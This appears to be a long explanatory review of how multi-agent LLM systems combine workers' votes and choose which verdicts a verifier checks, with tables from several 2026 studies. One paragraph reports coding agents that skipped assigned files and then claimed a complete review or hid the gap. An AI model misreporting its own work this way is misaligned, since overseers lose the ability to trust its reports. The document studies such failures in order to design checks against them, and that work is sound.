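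GPT-6 Luna hardly followed the instruction. With independent reports, the rule gave a different answer from the starting probability in 415 puzzles, and Luna gave the rule's answer in only one. Yet its squared error fell from 0.079 to 0.065, apparently because the instruction made it less likely to repeat the starting probability. A developer who checked only whether models obeyed the instruction would have ranked the four almost exactly backwards for independent reports.

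Shao and colleagues calculate that counting each source once by the majority view of its reports, rather than by its earliest report, more than halves the squared error when the reports are independent. They also tried a note explaining that a copy adds nothing while a separate report from the same source may add something. The note never raised any of the four models' squared error by more than 0.0002. But it helped Haiku little with copies, lowering the error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the instruction to count each source once.

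A developer who does not know the correlation can still test whether such an instruction helps. Shao and colleagues suggest running the model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and comparing the squared differences between its stated probabilities and the outcomes. They recommend repeating the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

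## What should a branch pass upward, and which verdicts should be checked?

Developers who can't tell how far their workers' errors depend on one another still have to decide what the branch leads send to the chief and which of the chief's verdicts a verifier should check. A verifier is an agent, program or person that gives a second verdict. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) examines both decisions in a model with nine workers.

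### A model of nine votes

Nine workers each vote true or false on a claim. In 90% of cases conditions are ordinary, and each worker is wrong 20% of the time. In the other 10% the workers share a failure, such as a false document that they all read, and each worker's error rate rises to 80% in one version of the model and 90% in another. Within each kind of case, the workers err independently.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni assumed these rates and calculated the exact probability of each of the 512 possible sets of nine votes, without running any language model. The results therefore have no sampling error, but they are only as realistic as the assumed rates.

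The 80% version matches the earlier example of workers who all read the same documents, because a worker who correctly reads a misleading document gives the wrong answer. The 90% version would fit misleading evidence that is easier to read than ordinary evidence, such as a press release with its false conclusion in the headline.

### Verdicts or counts

In a flat system, the chief receives all nine votes and follows the majority. In a hierarchy, each of three branch leads can pass upward either the majority verdict of its three workers or how many of them voted true. The table shows how often the final answer is wrong, and its last column uses the 80% version.

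| What the chief receives | Messages to the chief | Wrong, no shared failures | Wrong, shared failures in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes | 9 | 1.96% | 11.57% |
| Three branch verdicts | 3 | 3.02% | 12.42% |
| Three branch counts | 3 | 1.96% | 11.57% |

Verdicts lose information about how many workers agree. Suppose two workers in the first branch, two in the second and none in the third find the bus claim true. Two leads report "true" and one reports "false", so a chief that counts verdicts accepts the claim, even though five of the nine workers found it false. A chief that receives the number of workers from each branch can add them up, find that only four of the nine found the claim true, and reject it.

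The opposite reversal happens when the counts are one, one and three. The two methods disagree on 54 of the 512 sets of votes, all of which follow one of these two patterns, in any order of the branches. Under ordinary conditions, the reversal overturns a correct majority in 1.42% of cases and a wrong one in 0.35%, a net loss in accuracy of about one percentage point.

A count from zero to three takes two bits instead of one, a trivial increase for agents that exchange whole paragraphs. The count also lets the chief require more than a simple majority, as a newspaper might if printing a false claim would do it more harm than dropping a true one.

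Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the benefit of choosing the threshold this way. They collected votes from 28 language models on four kinds of approve-or-reject question, chose thresholds using half of the questions, and tested them on the other half. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25, with wrong acceptances and wrong rejections weighted by their assumed severity. Using those weights to choose the threshold, but treating the models as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also allowing for the measured dependence reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from using the weights, which a chief can do only roughly if it has three verdicts and no counts.

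Adding up the branches' counts can be less accurate than voting among their verdicts. In the nine-vote model, a shared failure affects all three branches. Suppose instead that it affects only one branch, so that all three of its workers are wrong, while the other six workers each err 20% of the time. The total is then wrong in 34% of cases, because only two more errors are needed for a wrong majority. A vote among branch verdicts is wrong in 20%, because the failed branch has only one vote of three. A chief that receives each branch's counts separately can work out the verdicts too. It can then use whichever rule suits the failures it expects, which a chief that receives only verdicts can't do.

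Counts still omit the workers' caveats and reasons, and they help only if the leads report them honestly.

### What an exact count cannot repair

When shared failures occur in 10% of cases, the error of the flat vote rises from 1.96% to 11.57%. Shared failures account for 9.80 percentage points of the 11.57%, and ordinary cases account for 1.76. The hierarchy with exact counts has the same error because it always reproduces the flat majority, even when that majority is wrong.

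Voting makes the shared failures worse. A single worker is wrong in 80% of them, but the majority of nine is wrong in 98%, because each worker is more likely to be wrong than right in these cases. As with Dietrich and List's jurors, adding more workers would bring the overall error down only to 10%.

### What a check is worth

In the model, a check replaces the majority's verdict with the verifier's. For now, the verifier is wrong 2% of the time, whether or not there is a shared failure. The chief doesn't know which cases are shared failures, but it can see the margin, which is the difference in votes between the two sides. A 5–4 vote has a margin of 1, and a unanimous vote a margin of 9.

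Let w(m) be the share of cases with margin m, e(m) the majority's error rate in those cases, and v(m) the verifier's. Without checks, the overall error is the sum of w(m) × e(m) over all margins. If the system checks a fraction g(m) of the cases at each margin, the error becomes

the sum of w(m) × [e(m) − g(m) × (e(m) − v(m))].

Each check at margin m therefore reduces the expected number of errors by

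e(m) − v(m).

The best use of a limited number of checks is to start with the margin where this difference is largest and work down. If the difference is negative, a check does more harm than good.

The majority's error rate at each margin depends on how often ordinary cases and shared failures produce that margin. In the 80% version, 10,000 cases would include 9,000 ordinary ones and 1,000 shared failures. About 743 of the ordinary cases end in a 5–4 vote, and the majority is wrong in 149 of them. About 83 of the shared failures end in a 5–4 vote, and the majority is wrong in 66 of them. The majority is therefore wrong in 215 of the 826 cases that end 5–4, or 26%. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

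| Vote | Share of cases, 80% version | Majority wrong | Share of cases, 90% version | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 8.3% | 26.0% | 7.5% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 17.9% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 30.2% | 10.1% | 28.9% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 30.2% | 10.0% | 31.1% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 13.4% | 10.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

In the 80% version, checking a hundred 5–4 votes removes 24 errors, and checking a hundred unanimous votes removes eight. A wider margin makes an ordinary mistake less likely but not a shared failure, because workers lean equally strongly in shared failures and ordinary cases, and so are equally likely to be unanimous in either. As the margin widens, the majority's error rate therefore falls towards 10%, the frequency of shared failures, but no lower.

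### When unanimous votes are the ones to check

If the workers' error rate in a shared failure rises from 80% to 90%, they agree more often in shared failures than in ordinary cases. All nine are right in 13.4% of ordinary cases (0.8⁹), while all nine are wrong in 38.7% of shared failures (0.9⁹).

In 10,000 cases, the 9,000 ordinary ones produce about 1,208 unanimous votes, nearly all right, and the 1,000 shared failures produce about 387, nearly all wrong. So 387 of the 1,595 unanimous votes, or 24.28%, are wrong. Checking now removes 22 errors per hundred unanimous votes and 19 per hundred 5–4 votes. If the other rates stay the same, checking a unanimous vote removes more errors on average than checking a 5–4 vote once workers err in more than about 88% of shared failures.

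In this version, the chief should be more confident after a 6–3 vote, when the majority is right 96% of the time, than after a 9–0 vote, when it is right 76% of the time. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed with examples from archaeology, law and cryptography that further supporting evidence can reduce confidence when a systemic failure is possible. Li and Hai similarly find that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality if the models' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones.

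A common approach is to send a case to a human reviewer when the agents disagree. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) discusses this approach but does not evaluate it. In the paper's own model, a shared failure causes all three agents to fail at once. If they all give the same wrong answer, the reviewer never sees the case.

### Three ways to spend the same checks

Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared three rules that make the same expected number of checks, each using the same amount of the budget. One checks every vote of 5–4 or 6–3. Another checks cases at random. The third checks vote margins in order of expected gain, highest first, until the budget runs out.

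| Workers' error in a shared failure | Cases checked | Error with no checks | Close votes checked | Random checks | Ranked by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24.06% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

In the 80% version, the close votes are also the most valuable to check, so the ranked rule checks the same cases. In the 90% version, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, because more than two-thirds of the checks go to 6–3 votes, which are the safest. The ranked rule instead checks every unanimous vote, then every 5–4 vote, and uses the small remainder of its checks on 8–1 votes.

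The reversal depends on how many checks are available as well as on how severe the failure is. In the 90% version, 5–4 votes make up 7.5% of cases. If a developer can check only that many cases, checking the 5–4 votes would leave an error of 10.3%, compared with 11.0% for random checks and 10.1% for checking unanimous votes. A developer with few checks therefore loses little accuracy by choosing the 5–4 votes, even when shared failures are severe.

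The 6.73% figure is also a best case, because the ranked rule uses the true error rates. A real system would have to estimate them and might rank the margins wrongly.

### A verifier that shares the failure

So far the verifier has been right 98% of the time, even when the workers were misled. If the verifier reads the same false document as the workers, it may be misled too. At worst, it is always wrong in a shared failure and wrong 2% of the time otherwise, so the overall error rate is 11.80%.

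In the 80% version, checking every case with this verifier gives an overall error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% from checking none. The verifier's error rate is the same at every vote margin, and the majority's is higher only at 5–4. Checking only the 5–4 votes lowers the overall error rate to 10.39%, because many of them are ordinary mistakes that the verifier can still correct.

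The argument for checking unanimous votes is weakened more. In the 90% version, the formula gives this verifier an error rate of 25.8% on unanimous votes, compared with the majority's 24.3%, because it would confirm nearly every shared failure and occasionally overturn a correct verdict. If a verifier is wrong in more than about 17% of shared failures, 5–4 votes again become the best ones to check.

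A verifier for unanimous votes therefore needs evidence that the workers did not use. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested how much this matters for agents that propose changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job or altering a database. Two verifiers had to approve each proposal. In some cases, the verifiers and the proposing agent used the same outdated data, which made an unsafe change look safe. The table shows how often both verifiers approved an unsafe proposal.

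| | Both read the shared source | One reads an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped far more than changing the model, and not simply because the verifiers rejected more proposals. The system completed 45.3% of tasks safely without human help when it used the same model twice with an independent source, compared with 40.6% when it used two different models with the shared source. But an independent source can also fail. When every source was degraded, two different models with access to both sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals.

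A verifier must also be able to interpret a better source to benefit from it. In another test, on questions about financial tables, one small model rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of the unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Zheng and colleagues used small models throughout and built most of the faults themselves, so the size of the source effect may differ in other systems.

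A verifier also does not always do the checking it reports. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The paper recommends that a verification report state what the verifier checked and where, separately from how confident it is. A chief that knows a verifier read only the press release can give less weight to the verifier's approval of the bus claim.

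### What real panels get wrong

Whether a real system resembles the 80% or the 90% version is an empirical question, and the answer seems to vary by task.

Close votes were the better ones to check in a test on computer code. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) asked seven language models from different companies to judge 3,241 solutions to programming problems. The verifier was a program that ran the first fifth of the tests for each problem. The panel's majority was right on 82.4% of solutions, but on only 62.1% of those decided by a 4–3 vote. Letting the verifier decide these close cases, which were 16.2% of all solutions, raised overall accuracy to 85.6%. Based on Shu's figures, accuracy would have been about 83.3% if the verifier had decided the same number of solutions chosen at random.

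Shu reports that checking votes with wider margins gained nothing, but this is because the verifier replaced only one judge's vote, which can't change a 5–2 result. If the verifier had replaced the whole verdict, as in the nine-vote model, every hundred checks would have removed about 20 errors on 4–3 votes and two on wider votes. That still strongly favours checking close votes. However, 370 of the panel's 569 mistakes were on votes of 5–2 or wider, so a rule that checks only close votes would miss them.

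This verifier had an advantage because the tests it ran were part of the set that defined a correct solution. By itself it was right 87.6% of the time, more often than the panel, and it ran in a fraction of a second. In such a case it makes more sense to run the verifier on everything.

Unanimous answers are much less reliable on some medical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), language models agreed unanimously on 55 to 59% of the questions in three medical sets, and 13.4 to 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set meant for experts, they agreed unanimously on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong. Even a moderately good independent verifier would correct many of these errors. But the figures don't show that split votes were any more reliable, so they don't settle which votes to check first.

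The same work tested a less demanding check, which asks the models the question again and shows them retrieved evidence against their answer. On the three main sets, the models abandoned 14.0 to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3 to 5.5% of correct ones. Abandoning an answer is therefore a useful sign that it needs a proper check, but the models kept at least 73% of the wrong answers.

Elsewhere, shared mistakes were rare. The four models in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on six of 198 difficult science questions. On one of those six, all four gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. A verifier that followed the same convention would have approved their answer.

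### Estimating the rates in a live system

The value of a check depends only on how often the majority and the verifier are wrong at each margin, so a developer can decide which verdicts to check without knowing how often shared failures happen or how badly they affect the workers. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating both error rates by sampling cases across all the margins and getting trusted answers for them. The developer can then test on a separate set of cases whether the resulting rule reduces errors.

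The sample has to include unanimous votes. If a system checks only close votes, its unanimous verdicts could often be wrong without anyone noticing. The trusted answers must also come from a source other than the workers' evidence. For the bus claim, this might mean timing the buses.

With a sample of 100 unanimous votes, a developer could usually detect a serious problem, such as an error rate of 24% rather than 10%. Deciding whether unanimous votes, at 24.3%, are really wrong more often than 5–4 votes, at 20.8%, would take more than a thousand of each, but a mistake about that ranking would matter little.

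*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) suggests that estimating shared failures from the correlations between pairs of models, which are easier to measure, would understate them. All 67 models it examined failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, while statistical models based on pairwise correlations predicted between 2.1% and 2.6%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the bottom of that range is above the predictions.

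Developers can also cause failures deliberately, for example by giving every worker a document they know to be false. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) does this with three simulated reviewers, two of whom must approve a task. When the reviewers shared a retrieval fault, the group failed on 96.7% of unsafe tasks, up from 0.7%. Testing real agents this way would show how workers and verifiers behave during a failure, but not how often failures happen in normal use, because the developer decides how many to create.

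Factors other than the vote margin could also guide which cases to check. Krishnamaneni and Kurni point to CAVEAT, a 2026 preprint by Guo, Jin and colleagues, which allocates verifier calls according to the dependencies among claims and the correlations among judgements. Such a method could in principle check a claim on which many others rest. In the bus example, a single check of the dates in the press release might expose the error in all nine reports, whatever the vote.

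## Which aggregation and cross-checking methods allow for dependent votes?

A majority vote uses only the votes. A chief that also has the workers' accuracy rates, their past rates of agreement or the reasons for their votes can use other rules, but none of these rules corrects all shared errors.

### Weights based on accuracy

If votes are independent given the true answer, the best rule is a weighted vote. On a true-or-false question, a worker that is right with probability x gets the weight

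ln(x / (1 − x)).

An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20 and an accuracy of 0.7 gives 0.85, so one worker with 90% accuracy outweighs two with 70% accuracy, but not three. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to questions with more than two options. When all workers are equally accurate, as nine copies of one model are, the rule is the same as a majority vote.

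These weights don't account for dependence. Suppose two workers that are each right 70% of the time accept the bus claim, but the second copied the first. A third, independent worker that is right 80% of the time rejects it. The weighted vote accepts the claim, because the first two workers' combined weight of 0.85 + 0.85 is more than the third's 1.39. The copy adds no evidence, so the chief should compare 0.85 with 1.39 and reject the claim.

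Measuring accuracy normally requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues instead estimate it from how often the workers agree. If two workers with accuracies x and y err independently, they agree on a true-or-false question with probability

x × y + (1 − x) × (1 − y).

A program records how often each pair of workers agreed in the past and finds the worker accuracies that best fit those records. Copies can make these estimates badly wrong. If two copies and one independent worker are each right 70% of the time, the copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third worker 58% of the time. The best fit is then 100% accuracy for both copies and 58% for the third worker, so the copies would decide every vote.

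### Comparing votes with predictions

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017 for human crowds, picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose most people accept the bus claim and expect everyone else to accept it too. A few know about the school holidays and expect most others to overlook them. Almost everyone predicts few votes for "false", so "false" can win with a minority.

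Ai and colleagues calculate the predictions from past answers, for example from how often one model says "true" when another does. They found the original rule did worse than a majority vote in this setting. Their inverse version uses the predictions that would apply if each of the other models had given a different answer.

They illustrate the difference with four workers, two who are always right and two who guess. If both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. Because the two reliable workers have always agreed, the original rule predicts 2.33 votes for their answer and rejects it when it gets only two. The inverse rule predicts 1.67 votes, so it accepts the answer. Over all possible votes, the original rule is right 75% of the time, a majority vote with random tie-breaking 87.5%, and the inverse rule 100%.

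The inverse rule works here because the workers who agree are reliable. Two copies that are right only half the time would produce the same pairwise agreement, and the rule would give them just as much weight.

Ai and colleagues tested both approaches on the answers of four older models from different families. The estimated weights in the table come from the models' agreement with one another, without using known answers.

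| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two responses | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General knowledge, four options | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over a majority vote were between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. Four voters can tie, and the majority vote broke ties at random. The models were similar enough in accuracy that one would seldom have outweighed the other three, so a large part of the gain probably came from breaking ties more accurately. Some combinations that included weaker models gained up to 14 points.

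Ai and colleagues also picked out general-knowledge questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. A majority vote could get these right only through a tie-break, and it did so on 17.2% of them. The estimated weights raised this to only 24.8%, and the inverse rule to 18.7%.

### When some questions are harder than others

Differences in question difficulty make workers' errors correlate even if the workers have nothing else in common. In an example from Ai and colleagues, 70% of questions are so easy that two workers always get them right, and the other 30% are so hard that both guess. Each worker is right 85% of the time, so if their errors were independent, both would be right on 72.25% of questions. They are actually both right on 77.5%.

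Ai and colleagues prove that a weighted vote can remain the best rule for choosing an answer in such cases. In their model, a worker's probability of being right on a true-or-false question is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × b)),

where a measures how easy the question is and b measures the worker's ability. The weights are the values of b. An easier question makes every worker's vote stronger evidence by the same factor, which does not change which side has more weight behind it.

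A chief that assumed the workers were independent would be overconfident when they agreed. In the example, the two workers are right 91% of the time when they agree, but the chief would calculate 97%. The model requires *a* to be positive, so a worker can do no worse than guess, however hard the question. It therefore doesn't cover a misleading press release that makes most workers choose the wrong answer.

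### Ising models

A rule can allow for dependence more directly by estimating which workers tend to vote together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

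exp(sum over judges of hⱼ × Jⱼ + sum over pairs of Wⱼₖ × Jⱼ × Jₖ).

The parameter hⱼ reflects judge j's own tendency to vote yes. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k vote yes together more often than their separate tendencies would explain.

In the simpler version, the couplings are the same for true and false claims, so the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights account for redundancy. Two perfect copies would together get the weight of one worker, which would correct the earlier mistake about the bus claim.

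In the fuller version, the couplings depend on whether the claim is true, so the amount of agreement is itself evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an extreme case in which every judge votes yes half the time, whether the claim is true or false. Most of the judges vote the same way on true claims, whether yes or no, but split about evenly on false ones. A rule that uses only each judge's accuracy can't distinguish true claims from false ones in this case, but a rule that uses the size of the margin, regardless of which side won, becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows.

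Real judges are unlikely to behave like that, but Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a gap can remain when each judge is better than chance. If the judges sometimes make the same mistake, a rule that assumes independence counts their agreement as strong evidence for the wrong answer, and adding judges does not remove the error.

The method was tested on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The program had no known answers to learn from, so it alternated between estimating the answers from its current model of the judges and re-estimating that model from those answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over 20 trials.

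| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains of 8 to 10 points over a majority vote are much larger than the typical gains from weighting, though the tasks and models differ. They also depended on having the same judges' votes on 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. Nine workers form 36 pairs, so the fuller version would have to estimate 72 couplings, two per pair. A hierarchy that changes its workers' models or instructions for each job would not have such a record of votes.

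Chang and Zhang's warning applies here too: without some known answers, the program may learn to recognise official-sounding claims instead of true ones.

Better weights do not always reduce error. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model of nine votes, the workers are interchangeable and the majority is more likely to be right than wrong, whatever its margin. The majority's verdict is therefore the best guess, and no rule that uses only the votes can reduce its 11.57% error.

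### Covariance intersection

All these rules need information about how the workers behave. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997 for combining sensor data, is designed for cases in which nobody knows how the errors are correlated. Suppose two workers estimate how much journey times fell. Their estimates are a and b, with error variances A and B. The rule chooses a number w between 0 and 1 and calculates a combined estimate c with a variance C:

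1/C = w/A + (1 − w)/B

c = C × [w × a/A + (1 − w) × b/B].

If the errors in the two reports were independent, the chief could add their full precisions, 1/A + 1/B. Covariance intersection instead multiplies the precisions by weights that add up to 1, so the chief doesn't count shared information twice. The true error variance of the combined estimate c is never more than the calculated variance C, whatever the correlation between the errors, as long as A and B don't understate the error variances of the two reports.

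This caution can greatly overstate uncertainty. For a single quantity, C is lowest when all the weight goes to the more precise estimate, so combining nine equally precise reports gives no lower a variance than using one. In Bara's model, with source and reading errors that each have a variance of 1, one report has a variance of 2. The average of nine reports from one source has a true variance of 1.11. Covariance intersection gives 2, while assuming independence gives 0.22. If the nine reports came from nine different sources, 0.22 would be correct, and the interval from covariance intersection would be three times as wide as necessary.

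Covariance intersection reduces error more when workers know different things. Suppose one worker's error variance is 1 for weekday journeys and 4 for weekend journeys, and another's is 4 for weekdays and 1 for weekends. With equal weights, the method gives a variance of 1.6 for each kind of journey. The total is 3.2, compared with 5 for either worker alone and 1.6 if their errors were known to be independent.

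A variant called split covariance intersection applies the caution only to the part of the error that may be shared. In Bara's example, it can average out the nine unrelated reading errors and give exactly 1.11. To use it, the chief must know how much of each report's error comes from the source and how much from the reading.

For true-or-false verdicts, the equivalent method averages the workers' log-odds instead of adding them. Nine reports that each give a probability of 0.70 then combine to 0.70, whether or not they are copies.

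None of this corrects an error that the workers failed to allow for. If all nine trust the press release and report a narrow range around 20%, the combined range will be narrow and wrong. Language models' own uncertainty estimates are also a weak basis for the calculation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

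### Synthesis by a language model

Having a branch lead or chief read the reports and write an answer is also an aggregation rule. It can use the workers' reasons, which a vote discards, but it relies on the model to tell good reasons from bad ones and does not by itself remove duplicates.

In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested syntheses of model reports on multiple-choice questions. Eight models answered each question with five prompts, producing 40 reports per question. A summarising model then read some or all of these reports and chose an answer.

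The result depended heavily on which model did the summarising. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with all 40 reports as input, Aya was right 65.8% of the time and AceReason 31.3%. A synthesis can also be less accurate than the reports it summarises. Aya was right 34.9% of the time when it was given five reports from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate of the eight models. Gemini alone was right between 46% and 50% of the time, depending on the prompt.

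The order of the reports also affected the summariser's accuracy, whereas it would not change a vote count. In a test with AceReason and five reports, putting the most accurate model's report last instead of first raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on the three sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the summariser gives more weight to what comes last.

Telling the summariser how accurate each model was had larger effects. It raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on expert-level questions from many subjects, but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on questions about cause and effect. On the mathematics problems, the effect ranged from almost nothing to a gain of 4 points when the reports were in random order. These results come from one summariser and one group of models, so the effect sizes may differ for others. Still, a developer can't assume that adding correct information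 about reliability will improve the answer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that syntheses can beat votes because they use the written reasons, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The best syntheses of five reports scored 76.5% on the expert-level questions and 81.2% on the causal ones, about the same as a weighted vote over all 40 reports (76.2% and 81.4%). The mathematics results are harder to interpret because Aya's score with all 40 reports is listed as 64.5%, 74.6% and 65.8% in three comparisons where it should have been the same. The weighted vote scored 64.4% on mathematics.

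The syntheses used far fewer reports, which would be an advantage if the reports were hard to produce. But choosing the right five required 400 questions with known answers and, for the most successful method, 16,000 calls to the summariser.

### AgentAuditor

A summariser that reads nine full reports can easily notice that eight of them agree. AgentAuditor, a method from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, instead directs a model to the points where the workers' reasoning differs. It works as follows:

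1. A program splits each worker's reasoning into short steps, such as one calculation or one factual claim.
2. It arranges the steps in a tree. If a worker's next step is close enough in meaning to one that is already there, the program merges the two. If not, it starts a new branch.
3. It finds every point where the tree divides.
4. At each of these points, an auditor model receives the shared steps that came before and the next few steps along each branch. It chooses a branch by checking the facts, the logic, the constraints of the problem and any assumptions.
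5. The program follows the chosen branch to the next division and eventually to an answer. It can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong, and compare their answers at the end.

In the bus example, eight workers might conclude that the claim is true because the release reports a fall of a fifth. The ninth notes that one of the two weeks was during the school holidays. After merging, the auditor compares two lines of reasoning instead of eight reports with one.

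The auditor can still see how many workers support each branch. Yang and colleagues therefore also train it on pairs of correct and incorrect branches, chosen so that the number of supporters does not reveal which is correct.

The tests of AgentAuditor used small open-weight models in four existing multi-agent systems, with three sets of mathematics problems and one of general-knowledge questions. Across all of these, AgentAuditor was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a majority vote and 55.8% for a model judge that read the full reports. On school mathematics, it beat a majority vote by 3 to 6 percentage points in the main test, but by less than 1 point with a stronger model, for which a majority vote was already right about 93% of the time.

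The next table separates cases where the majority was right from cases where only a minority was right. It also includes a model that solved each problem again.

| Method | School maths, majority right | School maths, only a minority right | Competition maths, majority right | Competition maths, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
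| Model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

On school mathematics, AgentAuditor overturned about 3% of correct majorities and chose the correct answer in 65% of cases where only a minority of agents had given it. It therefore beats a majority vote unless correct majorities are more than about 24 times as common as correct minorities. The model judge lost more correct answers than it rescued even when correct majorities and correct minorities were equally common, and correct majorities are usually more common. AgentAuditor also processed about 45% less text than the judge.

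These results do not separate the effect of the tree from that of the auditor's training. Merging steps by similarity is also risky, as Bara's experiments with similar and dissimilar wording suggest. If the program merges "fell by a fifth" with "fell by up to a fifth", the disagreement disappears before the auditor can judge it. Wrongly separating two equivalent steps only gives the auditor an extra comparison to make.

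AgentAuditor checks only the points where the workers' reasoning diverges, so it can't correct an error in the part they all share. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can do little if every worker makes the same mistake or none finds the right answer. It also judges the workers' reasoning without collecting evidence of its own, so a worker's doubts about the bus claim may look unsupported if the auditor can't look up the school holidays.

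### Would the worker have voted differently alone?

Agents that exchange messages may agree because they influenced one another. A developer can test this by rerunning a worker with the same task and evidence but without its peers' messages. Because language models' answers vary from run to run, the developer has to run the worker repeatedly with and without those messages and compare how often it votes "true". Distinguishing a 90% rate from a 60% rate takes about 30 runs of each version.

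If a worker accepts the bus claim in 90% of runs with the messages and 60% without them, the messages raise its acceptance rate by 30 percentage points. Yan and colleagues made a similar comparison for whole groups by removing a liar either before or after it had lied. Saving every worker's verdict before any messages go out takes less computation. This gives the chief votes free of peer influence, but it doesn't show how an individual worker would respond to a particular message.

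A worker may change its vote for a good reason, such as a peer pointing out a real flaw. To distinguish persuasion from conformity, the developer can add a third version that includes the peers' arguments but omits their names, their verdicts and the number who agree. If the worker changes its vote only when it sees the count, the change adds no evidence. If the argument alone changes the vote, the chief should examine the argument and count it once, however many workers it persuades.

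The test can't detect dependence that existed before the messages, such as dependence caused by a shared press release or a shared model. In these cases the workers' votes will look stable, and a developer could wrongly take that as a sign of independence.

### A verifier that cannot see the votes

A verifier that sees the vote may also defer to it. In the peer-review test by Xie and colleagues, the program chair saw the area chair's recommendation and almost always agreed with it. A simple precaution is to give the verifier the problem, the proposed answer and access to evidence, but not the vote count or the workers' confidence. The chief can still use the vote margin to decide which verdicts to check.

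The benefit depends on how often the verifier would otherwise defer. A check normally reduces the error rate by e − v, the difference between the majority's error rate and the verifier's. If seeing the votes makes the verifier adopt the majority's verdict in a fraction d of cases, chosen without regard to who is right, the gain falls to

(1 − d) × (e − v)

In the nine-vote model, a hundred checks of 5–4 votes remove 24 errors, but they would remove 12 if the verifier deferred half the time. If it always deferred, the checks would remove no errors and would still make the answers look confirmed.

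A verifier that can't see the votes still sees the proposed answer, and Kawada and Kellis's results suggest that a verifier similar to the workers will tend to find their mistakes plausible. The verifier could give its own answer before it sees the proposed one, or compare the competing answers in random order without knowing which has more votes.

Solving a problem again does not always give a better answer. In the AgentAuditor tests, the model that did this was wrong on about a quarter of the problems that the majority had got right. It probably saw the workers' reasoning too, so this result may not apply to a blind verifier. A developer should measure the verifier's accuracy before letting it overrule the workers.

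Withholding the votes also does not remove any evidence or training the verifier shares with the voting agents, so the verifier can still find the same press release and accept its comparison.

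## What can provenance records show?

A provenance record lists the sources, agents and steps behind a claim. A chief needs information about the workers' evidence to choose a verifier that avoids it. The record can also show shared origins that the chief can't reliably infer from the wording of reports.

### One claim from document to chief

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do. It recommends recording the sender, receiver, task, content, cited evidence and verification status of every message between agents. In the bus example, the record for one claim might look like this, where R1 identifies the press release.

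| Stage | Text passed on | Made from | What changed | Verification status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release R1 | "Journey times were up to a fifth shorter in the week of 10 August than in the week of 8 June." | The department's own timings | – | Timings not checked |
| Worker 1 | "Bus journey times fell by a fifth." | R1 | "Up to" and the dates removed | Not checked |
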